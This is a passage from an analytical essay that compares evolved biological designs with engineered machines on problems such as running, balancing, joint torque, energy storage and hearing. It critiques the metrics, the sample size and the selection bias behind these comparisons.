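| Power supply | Power delivered, kW/kg | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) |
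| Frame | Strength for its density, kPa·m³/kg | Under 90 | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Frame | Stiffness for its density, MPa·m³/kg | Under 10 | 71 (carbon fibre) |
| Muscle or motor | Torque (turning force), Nm/kg | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Muscle or motor | Power, W/kg | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Light sensors | Number | 100 million | 100 million |
| Strain sensors | Number | 100–10,000 | About 10 |
| Nerve or cable | Signal delay as a share of the leg's natural swing time | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
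| Brain or brain-like chip | Connections | 10 billion to 1,000 trillion | 10 million to 256 million |

When the best machine in each row is used, engineers lead on six of the ten measures, nature leads on three and one is a tie. A writer using this review would conclude that engineers were ahead from comparing parts, but the opposite from comparing whole runners, so the choice between parts and wholes can also bias a comparison.

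The team concludes that engineers don't yet know how to combine good parts into a good runner. It imagines a cyborg made of the best parts from biology and engineering, such as body fat, carbon-fibre bones and electronic nerves, and suspects that even a simulated version with unbreakable limbs would be less agile and robust than an animal.

One obstacle is that parts constrain each other. A stronger motor, for example, adds weight that the legs have to carry. Another obstacle is the number of combinations. Twenty design choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ possible robots, far too many to build or simulate.

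But the cyborg is a thought experiment, and the argument works by elimination. If the parts are good enough, the fault must lie in how they fit together. That doesn't follow if the table compares the parts on the wrong properties. Bone is good at stopping cracks from spreading and muscle can fit into awkward spaces, but the table includes neither advantage. In his commentary, Burden accepts that the usual measures of parts don't predict how well the whole will run, and calls for better ones.

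The robots' progress fits the team's explanation fairly well. Tiangong Ultra, which won the 100 metres in 2026, had taken 21.50 seconds a year earlier. Motors and batteries don't usually improve that fast, so better control probably accounts for much of the gain. Changes to the body may have helped too, since Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 cm before the 2026 games.

### Balancing

An upright body is unstable in the way that a pencil standing on its point is. If its centre of mass is at height h, a small lean that has started to grow increases over time t by a factor of

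e^(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a person, h is about one metre. If a correction takes a tenth of a second to begin, the lean has grown by 37% by then. For a body with its centre of mass only one centimetre up, the lean would be about 23 times larger, so a small runner needs faster reactions or a wide stance.

Burden and colleagues consider animals' ability to recover from disturbances unmatched, even though robots should have an advantage because signals travel through a network cable with about 900 times less delay than through a nerve. The crashes in Beijing support this view, since stopping from a sprint depends largely on balance. Nature wins on performance, but this verdict rests on expert judgement, because nobody on the team measured animals and robots on the same test.

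Animals don't need large brains for this kind of control. Burden's commentary mentions a parasitic wasp that loses more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 nerve cells as a pupa and can still fly and find hosts as an adult. He thinks he would struggle to balance a pendulum with 400 nerve cells.

The second verdict is "not comparable". Engineers often avoid the problem of balancing, for instance by giving a machine three legs so that it can stand without using energy. Comparing the energy used for balancing would require deciding whether such designs count.

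### Moving a joint

Muscles and motors both turn joints. Torque matters for lifting and pushing, and power (torque multiplied by speed) matters for moving fast. The table gives figures per kilogram from the review's supplementary materials.

| Actuator | Torque, Nm/kg | Power, W/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Human ankle muscles | 120 | |
| Human elbow flexors | 133 | |
| Human knee extensors | | 117 |
| Greyhound thigh muscle (biceps femoris) | 6 | |
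| Quail flight muscle | | 350 |
| Motors without gears (various models) | 14 | 667–10,000 |
| Geared motor in a German robot joint | 48 | 426 |
| Motor with a screw drive, University of Texas | 72 | 94 |
| Motor with a screw drive, MIT ankle | 164 | 329 |
| Cockroach leg muscle | 10–60 | 50 |
| Piezoelectric actuator in an insect-sized robot | 11 | 160 |

Burden and colleagues write that the best motors have at least ten times the power of muscle, and that motors can match muscle in torque with suitable gearing. Both statements are true, but only the second is about motors with gears. A motor without gears spins fast but produces little torque. An ideal 10:1 gear multiplies its torque by ten and divides its speed by ten, so its power stays the same, but the gear adds weight. If the gear weighs as much as the motor, torque per kilogram rises fivefold and power per kilogram halves.

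The three geared or screw-driven motors in the table produce 94 to 426 watts per kilogram, about the same as muscle. The earlier table's range of 1,000 to 10,000 comes from motors without gears, which have too little torque to match a human arm. Muscles specialise too, and the greyhound's large thigh muscles have very little torque for their weight, possibly a trade-off for contracting quickly.

The MIT ankle is the best single machine to compare with a human joint. It has about 1.4 times the torque per kilogram of human ankle muscles and 2.8 times the power per kilogram of the muscles that straighten the knee. However, the weight used for the machine leaves out its structure. The verdict on performance is near equal, because the ranges for muscles and geared motors overlap.

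Ordinary motors become much weaker for their weight at very small sizes, so insect-sized robots often use piezoelectric actuators, crystals that bend when a voltage is applied. The one in the table has three times the power per kilogram of a cockroach's leg muscle, but its torque is at the bottom of the cockroach's range.

Motors convert energy into movement more efficiently than muscle does. They can convert over 90% of the electricity they receive, whereas muscle fibres in most animals convert about 30% of their chemical energy. But *Minimally Actuated Walking* notes that ASIMO uses well over ten times as much energy as a person to walk, even though its motors are at least three to five times as efficient as mammalian muscle. If all of that energy goes through the motors, they must do at least 30 to 50 times as much mechanical work as a person's muscles to cover the same distance.

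### Storing energy

Body fat holds 39.5 megajoules per kilogram, or about 11 kilowatt-hours, and petrol holds about 13. Both need a container, which lowers these figures. Fat cells are 87% fat, so they hold about 9.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. BigDog, a petrol-powered robot, carries 4.73 kg of petrol in a tank weighing almost a kilogram, so the full tank holds 10.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The two are nearly equal on performance.

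The review nevertheless puts fat well ahead, at 6.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram against 2.7 for petrol and 0.2 for batteries. Fat comes out ahead of petrol because cells transfer about 70% of its energy to ATP, the molecule that powers muscles, while BigDog's small engine turns about 25% of the energy in petrol into movement.

However, the petrol figure is for mechanical work, while the fat figure is for ATP, which the muscles still have to turn into work. If muscles are 30% efficient, a kilogram of fat tissue provides about 2.0 kilowatt-hours of movement. That is less than petrol's 2.7, although BigDog then loses some of this in its hydraulics. A kilogram of battery provides about 0.17 kilowatt-hours through a motor that is 90% efficient.

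By this measure, fat is about 12 times as good as a battery, but neither fat nor petrol has a clear lead over the other, so the second verdict is also near equal. Limiting the comparison to batteries, which now power most legged robots, would turn it into a win for nature. This helps explain why Malzahn, Kashiri and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Advances in Mechatronics and Biomechanics Towards Efficient Robot Actuation* that animals keep going for days on their own energy while untethered robots last a few hours at most.

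Petrol is also an odd example of design beating evolution, because its energy comes from sunlight that algae and plankton captured millions of years ago. Engineers only extract and refine the fuel.

### Detecting sound

Hair cells in the inner ear turn vibrations into nerve signals and can detect a movement of about 0.3 nanometres. The supplementary materials convert this to strain, the movement divided by the length of the sensor, and get about one part in 100,000. Engineered strain sensors can detect strains between one part in 100 million and one part in 100 billion, so they look 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more sensitive.

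Comparing sensors by strain favours long ones, however. A movement of 0.3 nanometres is one part in 100,000 of the length of a 30-micrometre cell, but only one part in ten billion of the length of a three-metre sensor. The supplementary materials suggest that random thermal motion may limit both kinds of sensor. The figures also compare components that could detect sound, rather than ears and machines that do, because a strain sensor is not a microphone.

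The best verdict on performance is "near equal". The second best is "not comparable", because the engineered sensors are usually much longer than a hair cell.

### Liver function, chemical analysis and striking

No machine does everything a liver does. The liver breaks down toxins, stores sugar, and makes bile and many of the proteins in blood. The natural liver performs better, but energy use can't be compared because no complete artificial liver exists.

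In chemical analysis, engineers win on performance, because a mass spectrometer can identify and measure a substance, which a dog can't do. A dog's nose weighs far less than a laboratory instrument but doesn't do the same job, so the second verdict is "not comparable".

The wording of both problems strongly affects which side wins. "Liver function" names something an organ does, so a machine has to imitate the organ to count as solving the problem. "Determining chemical composition" describes what a laboratory does. The nose would do much better if the problem were "deciding whether food is safe to eat", which matters more to an animal.

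Striking gets no verdict because the list doesn't specify what a blow should achieve. A 10 kg hammer moving at 1 metre per second has the same momentum as a 1 kg hammer moving at 10, but the lighter one has ten times the energy (50 joules against 5). The better hammer depends on whether the aim is to push something over or to break it. Without a size limit, engineers would win easily with a pile driver, but that would mostly show that they can build large machines.

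### The verdicts

| Problem | Best performance | Per unit of mass or energy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Nature | Nature | Cheetahs are faster, and robotic rats use more power than rats |
| Balancing | Nature | Not comparable | Expert judgement |
| Striking | Not comparable | Not comparable | No agreed goal |
| Liver function | Nature | Not comparable | No machine does the whole job |
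| Detecting sound | Near equal | Not comparable | Thermal noise may limit both sides |
| Chemical composition | Engineers | Not comparable | A nose cannot list ingredients |
| Moving a joint | Near equal | Engineers | Similar torque, but motors waste less energy |
| Storing energy | Near equal | Near equal | Petrol and fat hold similar amounts |

Evolved designs perform better on three of the eight problems and engineered designs on one, while three are near equal and one is not comparable. On mass or energy, each is better on one problem, one is near equal and five are not comparable.

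Two small changes would reverse the result on performance. The engineers would win at running if robots were compared with people instead of cheetahs, and at detecting sound if hearing were measured by strain. They would then lead three to two. Drawing the problems by a fixed rule prevents people from choosing convenient problems, but they can still choose the animal and the metric.

### How little eight cases can prove

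Suppose engineers had won exactly four of the eight problems, with no ties. The natural estimate is that they win half of all such problems, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 16% to 84%, or roughly one problem in six to five in six. If the true share were 16%, engineers would still win four or more of the eight by luck about one time in forty, and if it were 84%, they would win four or fewer equally rarely.

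The real sample is even less informative because only four problems have an outright winner on performance. Engineers won one of the four, and the interval for their share runs from less than 1% to about 81%.

The number of cases needed for a margin of error d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the true share. This is largest when p is one half. A margin of ten percentage points then requires about 96 cases, and a margin of five points requires about 384. Even if all 32 problems on the list had clear winners and were a random sample of some larger set, the margin would be about 17 points.

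These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but five of the eight verdicts rely partly on the review by Burden and colleagues and its supplementary materials, so a mistake there could affect several at once. The review and its supplementary materials also disagree on the number of touch receptors people have, which is about 200,000 in the review and 20,000 in the supplementary materials.

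The rule isn't random either, because it leaves a choice of four starting points. Starting with the first problem would have given flying, travelling long distances, height of structure, tensile strength, detecting light, recording sound, detecting chemicals in the air, and elasticity. Engineers would probably do better on that set, since no organism is as tall as a skyscraper. It would have been better to choose the starting point by rolling a die.

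That set would have raised new disputes. On elasticity, the best material in the supplement is natural rubber, which stores about 63 times as much energy per kilogram as tendon. It is classed there as an engineering material, although it comes from a tree.

### What the list leaves out

A larger sample would narrow the margin of error, but it couldn't correct a bias in the list. The list omits self-repair and reproduction, where nature clearly leads, and navigation and learning, where the winner is disputed. Adding these four would give nature five wins on performance and engineers one, with two undecided.

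AI Impacts also compiled the list to compare engineers with evolution, so well-known contests such as flight may have come to mind first. A safer method would draw the same number of problems from each of two lists that other people made for other purposes, such as the categories in a patent office's index and the headings in a physiology textbook. Reviewers who didn't know which side the results would favour could then choose the metrics.

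### When people can improve on evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on enhancing human beings, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a theory of where to expect improvements. They suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why evolution hasn't already produced it if it is such a good idea, and they give three kinds of good answer.

The first is that conditions have changed. For example, birth used to limit the size of a baby's head, but caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. The second is that people's goals, such as being happy, differ from what evolution selects for.

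The third kind of answer is that evolution couldn't reach the design. Living cells don't have the chemistry to make some materials. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, for example, takes about 20 times as much energy as a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP. In other cases, a lineage is stuck at a local optimum or hasn't had time to evolve the design.

Both of the engineers' wins fit this account. Animals have little use for a full chemical analysis, so mass spectrometers serve a different goal. Electric motors need coils of continuous metal wire, which cells can't make. The near tie between petrol and fat also fits, because conditions have changed. Burden points out in a commentary that fat's advantage in range disappears once a robot can stop at petrol stations.

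However, a fitting explanation is easy to find once the result is known, and the three categories are broad enough to cover almost any win. The account explains the engineers' defeats less well. Robot builders have materials that evolution couldn't use, and their machines don't have to grow from a single cell or reproduce. These are reasons to expect them to win at running and balancing, but they lost both.

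This might not surprise Bostrom and Sandberg. Their chapter is about modifying a body that already works. They compare this to fitting a car with new wheels, which they say is much easier than designing a car from scratch. A running robot has to be designed from scratch. Its builders may have better materials than evolution did, but they also have to solve all the problems that evolution has already solved in an animal being enhanced.

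The liver is a better test because we can use the account to guess the result before looking at it. An artificial liver has to do what the natural one does, in the same body and for nearly the same purpose, so engineers gain little from changed conditions or different goals. To do better than the natural liver, they would need a design that evolution couldn't reach, and nobody has found one that does the whole job.
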